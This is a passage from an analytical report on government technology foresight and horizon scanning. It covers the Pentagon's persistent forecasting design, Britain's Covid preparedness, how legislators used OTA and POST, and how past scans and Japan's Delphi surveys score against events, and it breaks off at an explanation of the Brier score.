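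FUSE was a research programme planned to last five years, and it has ended. Its method would probably also work poorly for frontier AI, because companies can build a capable model without publishing how they did it, which leaves the software less to find.

### The design for a persistent forecasting system

While IARPA was planning FUSE, two Pentagon bodies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the research directorate, were looking for a system that relied more on people. In 2007 they had paid for a forecasting website called X2, later renamed Signtific. They also asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, how to build a better one.

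The National Research Council's committee argued that most forecasts are snapshots that soon go out of date. It proposed a "persistent" system that would continuously take in new information and revise its forecasts. The council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) explains how the system would work.

Someone first asks a question, such as whether the army will be able to move troops without petrol in 10 or 15 years. Contributors write stories about possible futures. Experts then work backwards from each important story to the present and draw up a roadmap of the inventions it would require and the prices, laws and habits that would have to change.

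Staff mark signposts on the roadmap. The National Research Council defines a signpost as a possible future event that reasonable people would agree had happened, and that is important enough to require a decision. Staff also choose measurements to watch and set a threshold for each. For example, if the cost of storing energy fell below a certain level, electric motors would become practical for ordinary cars. They track these measurements and revise the roadmaps. They keep rejected scenarios in case later evidence makes them plausible.

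The committee wanted contributors of many ages, countries and languages, because it thought that specialists often miss ideas from neighbouring fields and that young researchers produce many of the surprises. The public would suggest a wide range of possibilities and experts would refine them. Moderators or entry requirements could reduce the number of unhelpful suggestions. A separate team inside the Pentagon would handle secret questions.

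Signposts are the most useful part of the design because they link a warning to a decision in advance. For instance, an AI monitoring body could agree with ministers that a certain score on a test of hacking ability would trigger a review within a week. Officials would then have less room to argue about whether the result mattered.

The committee's standard for success is less convincing. It wrote that success depends on the value of the insights and the actions they prompt, and that the stories "do not have to be right". This makes some sense for rare events, since a list of only probable futures would miss most surprises. But by that standard a system could produce false alarms for years and still count as successful. The report's glossary includes a partial remedy, the "accountable prediction", which has an end date and a claim people can test and bet on.

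The committee estimated that a first version of the system would cost $5 million to $10 million, including maintenance, and recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies start building it. The committee had little evidence that the system was feasible. At a one-day workshop, all the invited experts who commented thought that builders could overcome the obstacles. But Signtific, the sponsors' own attempt, had produced data that the committee found "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The entries lacked detail, and the site had not recorded which regions or cultures they came from.

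Nobody seems to have built the full system, but AFCEA's *Military Trolls for Disruptive Technologies* describes a Pentagon prototype with a similar purpose. The prototype searched patents and English-language publications for emerging terms, and analysts decided which ones might be disruptive. Users had to start with a technology they already had in mind, so it could not yet find the unknown ones that had worried the committee most. Its developers preferred automation to human forecasts because of studies comparing the accuracy of the two. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues listed the tool as still under development in 2016. IARPA separately tested forecasting by large groups of people, in a programme that also drew on FUSE.

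### Covid-19 and the wrong pandemic

British planners expected a pandemic. A Foresight project in 2006 studied how to detect new infectious diseases over the following decades, and the government ranked an influenza pandemic among the most serious dangers in its risk assessments. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

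The government's 2017 public risk register estimated that pandemic influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that any other new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in a 2016 exercise called Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. After the exercise, the government did not create a testing, tracing and isolation system that it could expand quickly.

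The inquiry found that risk assessors had relied too heavily on a single scenario. They had focused on coping with the effects of a disease rather than stopping its spread, and had paid too little attention to how risks combine and who would be hurt most. It also found that plans for dealing with risks were only weakly connected to the risk assessments.

The inquiry traced part of the failure to a lack of challenge. It found that ministers did not hear a wide enough range of scientific opinion or question their advisers enough. The advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and groupthink affected their advice. The Commons committee made a similar complaint in 2014, but about the Cabinet Office's scanning programme rather than emergency planning.

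Hallett's team had the advantage of hindsight. Planners had good reasons to fear influenza, which had caused the worst pandemic of the twentieth century, but they could have prepared for it without assuming that any other new disease would kill so few people. More scanning would probably have helped little, because the government already knew that pandemics and new coronaviruses were dangerous. It needed someone with the authority to ask what would happen if the main scenario was wrong.

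The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, having "red teams" of outsiders challenge plans, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also called for an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. An AI monitor could make the same mistake as the pandemic planners if it tested every model for one well-known danger and treated a low score as evidence that the model was safe overall.

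### Two American foresight offices in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration moved against two of the US government's best-known foresight offices. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals, often looking 20 to 30 years ahead. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to disband the office and reassign its staff, but he also asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities.

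Before the closure, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had complained for years that the office spent money on outside research that had little to do with its purpose. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected to the closure and warned that it would leave the country less prepared for future conflicts. Grassley's complaint was a better reason to control the contracts more tightly than to break up the staff.

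The Strategic Futures Group was part of the National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for the whole intelligence community. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the coming decades that had appeared about every four years since 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that the group would close as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 per cent and save over $700 million a year.

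Gabbard's office gave other reasons besides saving money. It accused the group of pursuing a partisan agenda and said that the draft of its next report broke professional standards and conflicted with the president's national security priorities. The office did not publish the draft with the announcement, so outsiders could not check whether it broke those standards. Conflict with the president's priorities is a poor test of a long-range forecast, which may be most useful when it disagrees with current policy.

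Congress had to vote to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but a single official could order each of the 2025 closures. Scanners inside the executive branch work closer to the people who can act on a warning, but they can lose their jobs much faster if those people dislike the warning.

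## What legislators and their staff say they use

Advisory offices keep lists of what they publish but seldom know how readers use it. In autumn 1992, John Gibbons, director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), asked five of his staff to examine the office's policy analysis and find out what people in Congress thought of it. They finished in May 1993, and their report, *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), records how regular users saw the office about two years before Congress voted to close it.

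### How OTA reviewed its own reports

The managers of OTA's nine programmes nominated 27 full assessments as examples of good policy analysis. To save time, the team dropped one from each programme, including the electricity study, then read the other 18 and scored them from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Since the managers had picked work they thought good, OTA's typical report was probably worse than these scores suggest.

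The team also paid four former congressional staff, two from each party, to each judge three reports by their own criteria. It then telephoned 13 current staff from committees that often requested studies. Nine worked for the Democratic majority and four for the Republicans. Four of the 13 came from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The team asked them to name colleagues who did not find OTA's work useful, but the sample included no one from committees that rarely used OTA.

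| | OTA team (18 reports) | Former congressional staff (12 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 10 very good or excellent, 5 okay, 3 fair or poor | 4 had major problems of organisation and format |
| No index | 8 or 10 (the team gives both figures) | Not counted |
| Lapses of objectivity | 7 in one chapter, "one-third" in another | 5 |
| Little or no analysis of options | 8 | Not counted |
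| Average time to complete | 26 months | Not counted |

The former staff agreed most on three requirements: a report should be easy to read, objective and on time. Timeliness is part of what Cash and colleagues call salience, and objectivity affects both credibility and legitimacy. Ease of reading has no obvious place in their framework. The average report in the sample ran to 254 pages, and most of the current staff said they usually had time only for the summary. They wanted an index because they went back to the rest to look up particular points when drafting a bill. One former staff member warned that nobody would use even the best analysis if it was "buried in pages of unbroken prose".

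Almost everyone praised OTA's objectivity, but the judges disagreed about which reports lacked it. The team and the former staff judged ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed that two reports had lapses and that two others had none, but disagreed about the other six. Random guessing would have produced agreement on five reports on average. The counts in the table are therefore poor evidence about the bias of any particular report, even though both groups thought well of the office as a whole.

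The team was surprised to find that seven of the 18 reports contained recommendations, explicit or implied, and judged that only three supported them well. It could not find a written rule against recommendations, and the staff were confused about what the office allowed.

Complaints about timing were stronger. Studies took an average of 26 months, longer than the two-year life of a Congress, although the team warned that OTA's records of when studies began were unreliable. Congressional staff said that reports often missed the meetings at which committees amended bills. OTA could work faster, finishing a study of Moon and Mars exploration in about six months and one on car fuel economy in 15. Both had experienced directors who already knew something about the subject, and readers thought well of both studies. Late reports could still be useful, since the team found several laws that had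 drawn on OTA reports from up to five years earlier.

The team rated OTA's reports higher for describing the policy problem (an average of 3.8) than for their options (2.8). Project directors said they had developed the options mostly by brainstorming or by "sitting and thinking". Of the 13 current staff, four valued the options more, four valued the background more, and five wanted both. Nearly all thought OTA should analyse the effects of any options it listed.

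### What members of the UK Parliament use

*Improving the use of evidence in legislatures* (Rose, Kenny and colleagues, 2020) points out that few scholars have studied how legislatures use evidence. The largest study of the British case is *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed or interviewed 157 members and staff and followed two investigative committees and two bills, sometimes in private meetings. University College London and POST, Parliament's own science office, ran the study jointly, partly to inform POST's work.

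When asked whether research was useful to them, 83 of 85 respondents agreed that it was. This figure means little, because respondents used the word "research" for almost any information, and few people would admit that they don't use it. Their answers about sources are more informative. Of 23 MPs, 20 regularly used particular outside organisations, 18 used the House of Commons Library and five used POST. Of all 107 people who answered, including MPs' staff and Parliament's own employees, 16 named POST. Some interviewees knew almost nothing about it.

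These figures probably understate POST's reach. According to POST's entry in EPTA's comparative table, Parliament often includes POST's briefings in the packs that members receive before debates, so an MP may use POST's work and credit the Library. The result was much better in POST's own 2009 survey, where more than 80 per cent of 50 parliamentarians had used its briefings more than once in the previous year. But someone who used two briefings in a year may still not think of POST as a regular source.

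MPs trusted the Library partly because their opponents trusted it too. One told Kenny and colleagues that the whole House accepted a Library note as "beyond dispute". Parliamentary staff ranked the credibility of a study's methods third among their reasons for using it, whereas MPs ranked it tenth. MPs also had little time to look for research. None of the 11 who answered a question about time said they had enough, and most MPs mainly used material they had not asked for.

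Charities and lobby groups did well in these conditions because they knew the parliamentary timetable. After the government published a bill on small business and employment, the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, sent one MP a summary of its concerns within about 48 hours. Members often have only one night to take a position on an amendment, and a peer doubted that academics could ever answer that quickly. Non-profit organisations supplied most of the evidence in almost all the committees studied, and universities supplied little.

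### Law, framing and ammunition

Legislators can use the same report to write a law, to decide what a debate is about, or to attack an opponent. Some MPs and peers told Kenny and colleagues that they had put material from outside organisations directly into amendments. But research had little chance of changing a bill by the time a Commons committee examined it line by line, because the parties had usually taken their positions and party managers had a large say in choosing the witnesses.

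Research had more influence at the start of an inquiry, when it could frame the subject. A House of Lords official described how this happened. Before any written evidence arrives, staff use existing research to draft a briefing and suggest questions. If members like the questions, they put them to one witness after another, and the committee then has to deal with all the answers in its final report. A study can therefore shape the whole inquiry without appearing in the report.

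Using research as ammunition is easier to see. In the interviews, 25 people described using research to scrutinise the government or inform policy, and 16 described using it for background. Ten used it to support views they already held, six to make an argument or an MP look credible, and three to score political points. MPs mentioned these last three uses ten times and scrutiny seven times, while Parliament's impartial staff mentioned them three times and scrutiny 14 times. More people probably use research to score points than said so, since people do not like to describe themselves that way. One MP's researcher did, recalling the "great gusto and pride" of supplying the right figures after a rival had quoted wrong ones.

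Congressional staff also wanted material to use against opponents, and their criteria for a good OTA report included sound bites for members. Using reports this way can improve a debate, as it did when the researcher corrected the rival's figures. It can also hurt the office that wrote the report, because the losing side may remember where the figures came from, as some Republicans did after OTA's reports on missile defence.

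### Why use is hard to measure

Counting citations misses most of the ways legislators use technology assessment. In EPTA's comparative table, the German office points out that bills never quote the sources that inspired them and that technology assessment is only one of many sources of advice lawmakers receive. The Austrian institute says it can sometimes connect a project to a political decision but usually cannot. Citations also leave out telephone calls and briefings, including the advice OTA's analysts gave committee staff on the Clean Air Act. OTA's reviewers decided not to count impact at all and judged each report as a document.

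Surveys of users have a different weakness, because users can praise an office without giving anything up. Participants in OTA's review, for example, called it the best policy group in the government. The people who run such surveys also tend to have a stake in the results. OTA's staff reviewed OTA, and POST helped to study Parliament's use of POST. In 2014 the European Parliament's science and technology office, STOA, surveyed the 15 members of its own governing panel and some of the parliament's staff. Respondents considered STOA credible but thought it should do more to reach members outside the panel, whom the survey did not include. *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025) reports on a fellowship that the Commons Library and POST hosted. Such studies still have some value, because insiders get access that outsiders would not, and OTA's reviewers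 were quite hard on their own office.

Suppliers of research have similar incentives. Universities wrote case studies on the effects of their work for a 2014 national assessment of British research, and a fifth of these claimed substantial engagement with Parliament. Yet Kenny and colleagues found that universities were poorly represented in the evidence committees received.

Even users with no stake in the answer may not know which evidence influenced their work. Kenny and colleagues asked members of one Commons committee about research that the committee had commissioned while the study was under way. One MP thought the research had directly affected the inquiry, another thought it had mattered no more than ordinary written submissions, and some members did not know that the committee had commissioned any.

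Signs of use are more convincing when the user has to give something up. Germany's TAB reports that a growing number of committees have put its studies on their agendas, which takes up scarce committee time. TAB also once received nearly 70 suggestions for new studies when it had room for 12, but committees give up nothing by suggesting a study. Researchers can sometimes also trace the events that followed a study. According to the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, its study of the trade in human body materials led to a parliamentary round table, and a documentary from the same project led the cabinet to adopt an official position. This is stronger evidence than praise, but it comes from the institute itself, and the press was covering the subject heavily at the time.

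The University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving* quotes POST's head, Grant Hill-Cawthorne, who said in 2020 that the findings of the UK Parliament study had helped shape POST's strategy. By then POST had a unit that put academics in touch with parliamentary staff. POST named the study as a source and could point to a change, which is unusual, but nobody can say whether it would have set up the unit anyway.

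### Users' views and the closures

OTA's regular users said it was slow, as Robert Walker complained after it closed. But they wanted OTA itself to produce quicker and shorter studies. They also rated it above other organisations with similar tasks, which counts against the argument that those organisations already did the same work just as well.

The review team found much less support for the charge of partisan bias. It heard no complaint that OTA consistently took either party's side, but only four of the 13 current staff were Republicans, so it was not well placed to hear one. An outside expert complained that OTA preferred federal action, and only three of the 18 reports included an option for a smaller federal role. The team thought this might be reasonable for an office that advised Congress, but warned that leaving out the alternatives could make OTA look ideological.

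The review cannot test the claim that OTA closed for lack of demand, because the team questioned people who already used OTA. OTA could not have learned from a survey of satisfied committees that other members had never heard of it.

The British figures weaken the case that OTA closed for lack of demand. Few MPs named POST as a regular source, yet it is still open. OTA received some of the warmest reviews of any such office, and Congress closed it two years later. The two offices differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what protected POST. But asking regular readers whether they like an office's reports reveals little about whether the office will survive.

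## Past assessments and scans checked against events

Readers can like an office's reports without knowing whether they were right, so someone has to compare the warnings with events years later. Researchers have done this for Japan's long series of technology forecasts, a scan of threats to wildlife, Britain's health-technology scanning centre, and a list of supposed false alarms about health and the environment.

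### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

Suppose scanners flag 20 topics and five of them prove important. Ten important developments occur over the same period, so the scanners miss the other five. A quarter of their warnings are right (5 of 20), and they catch half of the important developments (5 of 10).

A scorer needs both figures. The scanners could have caught all ten developments by flagging everything, and they could have avoided most false alarms by flagging only what everyone already expected. It also matters how many candidates they chose from. With 200 candidates, the full score would be:

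| | Proved important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 hits | 15 false alarms | 20 |
| Not flagged | 5 misses | 175 rightly left out | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Picking 20 of the 200 topics at random would find one important topic on average, so these scanners found five times as many as expected by chance. They also left out 92 per cent of the unimportant topics (175 of 190), only slightly more than the 90 per cent that random picking would have left out.

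Lead time is the interval between a warning and the development. A hospital that needs two years to train surgeons gains little from a warning one year ahead. Evaluators can check the timing of predictions separately from whether they came true. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) did this by comparing the dates on which drug companies expected their products to be licensed with the actual dates.

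How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a warning leads to. If an official only reads a two-page brief after each warning, 15 false alarms waste little time. If each warning delays the release of a product, the harm from 15 false alarms may outweigh the benefit of five correct warnings.

Few people who check scans against events have compiled an independent list of important developments, so most published records include the share of warnings that came true but not the developments the scan missed.

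### Four OTA reports from the 1980s

No well-known scorecard compares OTA's reports with later events. OTA's 1993 review judged the reports as documents and did not test their accuracy. A researcher could draw a random sample of reports to check from OTA Archive's *OTA Publications*, which lists the office's output by year from 1974 to 1996.

A fair test would choose reports by date and subject and leave aside famous cases such as missile defence. Between 1985 and 1989 OTA published reports on information technology, office work, the national economy and electricity, which can now be checked against more than 35 years of events. Four reports are too few to calculate a hit rate for OTA, but they show the main difficulty in scoring, which is separating dated forecasts from conditional analysis. Anyone can check a dated forecast such as "A third of clerks will work from home by 2000", but nobody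 can check a conditional claim such as "The grid will cope if Congress opens it to competition carefully" unless Congress does so.

*Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), looks the easiest to check against events because its title specifies a period. About 45 million Americans worked in offices, and OTA thought computers and new communication systems were already changing patterns of employment there. The report began with the outlook for the technology up to 2000 and gave separate chapters to home-based and offshore office work. Both were good choices of subject, since American companies later moved a great deal of office work abroad and the pandemic sent millions of office workers home in 2020.

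In 2000, however, working from home was still unusual. Someone scoring the forecast at the end of the period in the title would probably call home working a false alarm, while someone scoring it in 2026 would call it a hit. It is also easier to choose a subject that later matters than to predict what will happen to it. To score OTA on home working, a scorer would need a claim about how many people would work from home and by when.

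The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D*, also from 1985, said that services such as cable television and information delivered over telecommunication channels "can potentially improve the quality of life", a claim that no later event could prove wrong.

The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* covered AI alongside computer architecture, fibre optics and software. Its AI pages covered the markets for AI and the costs of Strategic Computing, a Pentagon research programme. They also included a table of representative expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. The table described the field as it stood in 1985, so it was not a failed forecast, but anyone who used it as a guide to the future of AI would have been badly misled. Expert systems lost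 favour within a few years, and today's leading models learn from data instead.

OTA made bolder statements in its 1988 study of technology and the economy. The Los Angeles Times article *Technology to Create Massive Changes in U.S., Study Finds* reports that OTA expected new technology to reshape virtually every American product, service and job. OTA said that Americans in the twenty-first century should live longer and more productive lives than any earlier generation, but also that change could bring "graceless decline" and falling relative living standards. Nearly any outcome fits one of these two futures, so they cannot count as a success for OTA's foresight, though they might still help readers think about policy.

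OTA's 1989 electricity study found that the power system could cope with competition if Congress made the change carefully. In 1992 Congress gave the federal regulator more authority to order wheeling (carrying one company's electricity over another's lines), which was one of OTA's options, and wholesale competition grew. In 2000 and 2001, however, California, which had reorganised its own market, had soaring prices and rolling blackouts. OTA's defenders can say, perhaps rightly, that California did not make the change carefully, but the condition was so vague that they could have said this after almost any failure.

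This doesn't make the reports bad, because a legislator can use a sound account of what would follow from each policy option even if Congress chooses none of them. But these four reports don't prove that OTA foresaw the future or that it failed to.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record of technology forecasts that can be checked against events. Since 1971 it has run a national Delphi survey of future technology about every five years. Experts forecast anonymously in two rounds and see the group's answers before the second. They estimate when each development, or "topic", will happen, looking roughly 30 years ahead, and the organisers publish the median year. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

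In 2009, twelve expert panels checked the first five surveys and judged whether each topic had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). They found about 70 per cent of the topics at least partly realised. Yokoo, who works for the institute that runs the surveys, considers this evidence that the surveys are somewhat reliable.

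The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones. It was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A development forecast for 1980 that arrived in 2005 therefore counted as a success. According to *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, technology forecasters normally use the rate of implementation to measure predictive value. But organisers can raise that rate by asking about things that are bound to happen eventually.

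The 70 per cent figure also combines full and partial successes. A 2011 study by Tokyo's Institute for Future Engineering, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, separates the two and compares the surveys about 20 years after each was done.

| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
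| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After 20 years, only one topic in ten from the fifth survey had fully come true. This does not mean that Japan's experts had become worse at forecasting, because the mix of topics had changed. Experts expected 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey to be realised relatively soon, but fewer than 2 per cent of those in the fifth. The later surveys also included more topics about whether a technology would come into wide use, which depends on society as well as engineering and which judges often rate as "partly" realised. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics also rises as the years pass. The unrealised share stays at about 30 per cent, which suggests that those topics were out of reach for decades or had stopped mattering.

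The panels' verdict of "partly realised" was sometimes generous. By the end of 2009 they had judged that 13 topics from the fifth survey had been realised more than five years earlier than experts expected, though all of them only partly. One was AI that mimics the brain's thought process. Another was that new energy technology and less man-made heat would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance. Experts had expected this in 2016, and the panel judged it partly realised in 2009 even though the planet was still warming.

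Narrow wording could have the opposite effect. The fourth and fifth surveys forecast large amorphous silicon solar cells that would turn more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity. The panel marked this as unrealised. Solar panels have since passed 20 per cent, but with a different form of silicon, and the ninth survey stopped naming the material. The fourth survey also predicted electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signal. The panel thought this forecast had failed because few people needed them, but people did want to read news on a screen and got it through the internet instead.

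The verdict on a forecast can also change with time. The second survey forecast that people would be programming computers by voice by 1996, and in 2009 the panel attributed the forecast's failure to low demand. Today a person can describe a program aloud and have an AI model write it.

Experts did well at forecasting the services that networks would deliver, but less well at forecasting which technology would deliver them. In 1971 they expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected people to be able to search and view books, pictures and films in an electronic library by 2005. They never used the word "internet". They forecast that an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, would cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet overtook it.

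The surveys were poor at predicting breakthroughs. In the sixth survey, just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Experts in 1971 had predicted 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals, which was much closer. Yokoo attributes the error to the use of the median, which hides the few respondents who expect something sooner. For cancer, experts predicted advances too early. In 1977 they expected a way to prevent tumours from spreading by 1993, and each later survey gave a later date. By the ninth survey they expected the technique in 2023 and general use in clinics by 2032.

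A newer and more careful follow-up, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covers 1,596 topics from the sixth and seventh surveys (1997 and 2001), together with some from the fifth that had not come true. Researchers first searched press releases and news for evidence. They sent topics they could not settle to a network of experts, and people with experience of technology forecasting then reviewed the verdicts. As before, about 70 per cent of the topics had come true at least in part. The search for evidence makes this figure more trustworthy than panel opinion alone, but it still includes partial successes and does not test whether the forecast dates were right.

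### What the Japanese surveys asked about AI

Realisation rates cannot show which subjects the organisers left out. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤 [Kishimoto and Tomizawa], 2025) found 122 topics that mentioned AI in a search of every survey.

| Year of survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics naming AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

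The organisers had almost stopped asking about AI shortly before neural networks transformed the field, starting with image recognition in 2012. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks to earlier booms in AI, and point out that the organisers choose topics some years before publishing a survey. The search probably missed topics that described AI without naming it, such as speech recognition or robots, so the zero in 2010 may exaggerate the gap. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, the survey included a system that would understand what people said and join in the conversation.

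A list of topics that follows expert fashion will give the least warning about unfashionable fields, where a warning would be most useful. A high realisation rate can't reveal this weakness, because it covers only the topics that made the list.

### A conservation scan ten years later

A much smaller scan has a clearer record. In 2009 a group of conservation scientists and practitioners chose 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect wildlife. After ten annual scans, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, reviewed how each issue on the first list had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment. Six others had produced moderate effects, one had produced low effects and three had not emerged.

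The hit rate was therefore a third if only the widespread issues count, and 73 per cent if the moderate ones count too. The conservation group was looking for issues that few people knew about, so the 73 per cent is hardly comparable with Japan's 70 per cent, and a third is a respectable result for that kind of search.

However, *Ten Years On* judged success partly by attention, grouping "salience and effects" together. In 2019 people were writing a great deal about meat grown from cells, but hardly anyone could buy it. The reviewers were also largely judging their own scan. They started from the 15 issues on its list, so their counts leave out any important issues the scan missed. To find those, they would have needed a separate list of what had mattered most to conservation between 2009 and 2019.

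The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) reports that the group's most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, while vague ones are hard to respond to. The scan's budget was only £9,000 a year, so ten false alarms among 15 topics would be easy to justify if one of the other five led somebody to act in time.

### Britain's health-technology scanning centre

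Horizon scanners in health care predict which new drugs, devices and treatments will matter to hospitals. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the British horizon scanning centre as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. They treated the centre's prediction as the test and the technology's later impact as the disease, so they could count misses as well as hits.

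| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Important technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Unimportant technologies that it had left out | 73% | 64–80% |
| Warnings that were right | 14% | 6–30% |
| Dismissals that were right | 98% | 92–99% |

The centre flagged most of the technologies that proved important, but about six out of seven of its warnings were false alarms. The percentages imply that only about 6 per cent of the technologies proved important, so its warnings were right more than twice as often as random flagging would have been. Its 98 per cent accuracy on dismissals is less impressive, because dismissing every technology would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

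The interval around the first figure is very wide because there were so few important technologies. Five out of seven would give the same 71 per cent and almost the same interval, and with seven technologies, one more hit or miss would change the result by about 14 percentage points. Simpson and colleagues call the accuracy acceptable, which is reasonable if a warning only leads to a closer look. They worked at the University of Birmingham, where the centre was based.

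They also warned that their standard for deciding which technologies had mattered was imperfect, and later scorers have had trouble finding a better one. One possible standard is whether a health system went on to assess the technology in full. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, included full assessment reports when they examined Spain's scanning of medical devices and other non-drug technologies between 2016 and 2023. Such reports are independent evidence only if the scan did not help to bring them about. In England, scanning is an integral step in choosing which medicines the national assessment body will examine, according to *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*. An English scanner could therefore be scored as correct about a medicine just because its own work led to the assessment.

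### False alarms among regulated risks

Governments sometimes act on a warning about a danger that turns out not to be real, and critics of precautionary regulation say this happens often. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms and checked each one.

Their strict definition required that a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then journal articles.

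Only four of the 88 cases passed: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease. About a third turned out to be real risks. Acid rain was one of them, because a US government programme found in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. The evidence on another third, including long-term mobile phone use, was still uncertain when Hansen and Tickner wrote. Most of the rest were alarms that had not led to regulation, or cases where the action had reduced one risk and increased another.

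Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their study supports only the narrower conclusion that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, and nobody knows how many regulations those writers had considered. The share of false alarms among the cases, four out of 88, is therefore not the rate at which regulators act on false warnings. Estimating that rate would require starting with a complete list of precautionary regulations.

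The definition also makes it difficult to count a warning as a false alarm, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Undecided cases don't count as false alarms, but they don't show that the warnings were right either.

A body that issues warnings would also need a broader definition of a false alarm than a regulator would. Hansen and Tickner leave out the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no government regulated the vaccine in response. A scanning office that had passed on that warning would still have raised a harmful false alarm, since many parents refused the vaccine. False alarms that lead to action can be worse. The 1976 swine flu programme caused some deaths and diverted resources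 from other health risks.

### Hindsight and prevented harm

Everyone who scored these records knew how events had turned out. A judge who knows that microplastics became a major concern may easily read an old entry on plastic as a clear warning. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors of the European Environment Agency's first volume on ignored warnings asked contributors to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" and not by modern hindsight.

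This instruction made the verdicts on officials fairer, but it could not correct for the choice of cases. The volume covered disasters such as asbestos and the collapse of fisheries, where early warnings proved right. It left out warnings that sounded just as serious but came to nothing. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none strong enough to include. Readers can therefore learn how governments ignored good warnings, but not what share of all warnings were good.

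Scorers could reduce hindsight bias by setting the criteria for success when they issue a warning. They could also ask judges from outside the organisation to score old entries mixed with entries from other scans, although the judges would still know what happened afterwards.

Prevention is harder to account for. Simpson and colleagues note that health scanning is partly meant to help control how new technologies spread, so a successful warning may reduce the impact it predicted and then look like a false alarm. An AI monitor would have the same problem if a company fixed a dangerous model after it failed a test.

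The European volume suggested the millennium bug as a possible false alarm for later study. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that might misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Sceptics note that countries which did much less also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries used fewer computers, or used software that others had already repaired. A scorer who only checks whether disaster struck on 1 January 2000 would record a false alarm whether or not the repairs had prevented one. To tell the difference, the scorer would need to know which systems engineers had repaired, what faults they had found, and what happened to similar systems that nobody had repaired.

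## Forecasting studies and tournaments, including forecasts of AI

Readers may disagree about whether a warning without a date or a probability was right. Some researchers have avoided this problem by going through old reports and keeping only the forecasts precise enough to check. Others have run forecasting tournaments, where the questions are precise from the start.

### How the Brier score works

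Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year. To calculate the Brier score, the organisers count the outcome as 1 if the system passes and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the probability and square the difference. For N forecasts, with probabilities f and outcomes o, they take the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

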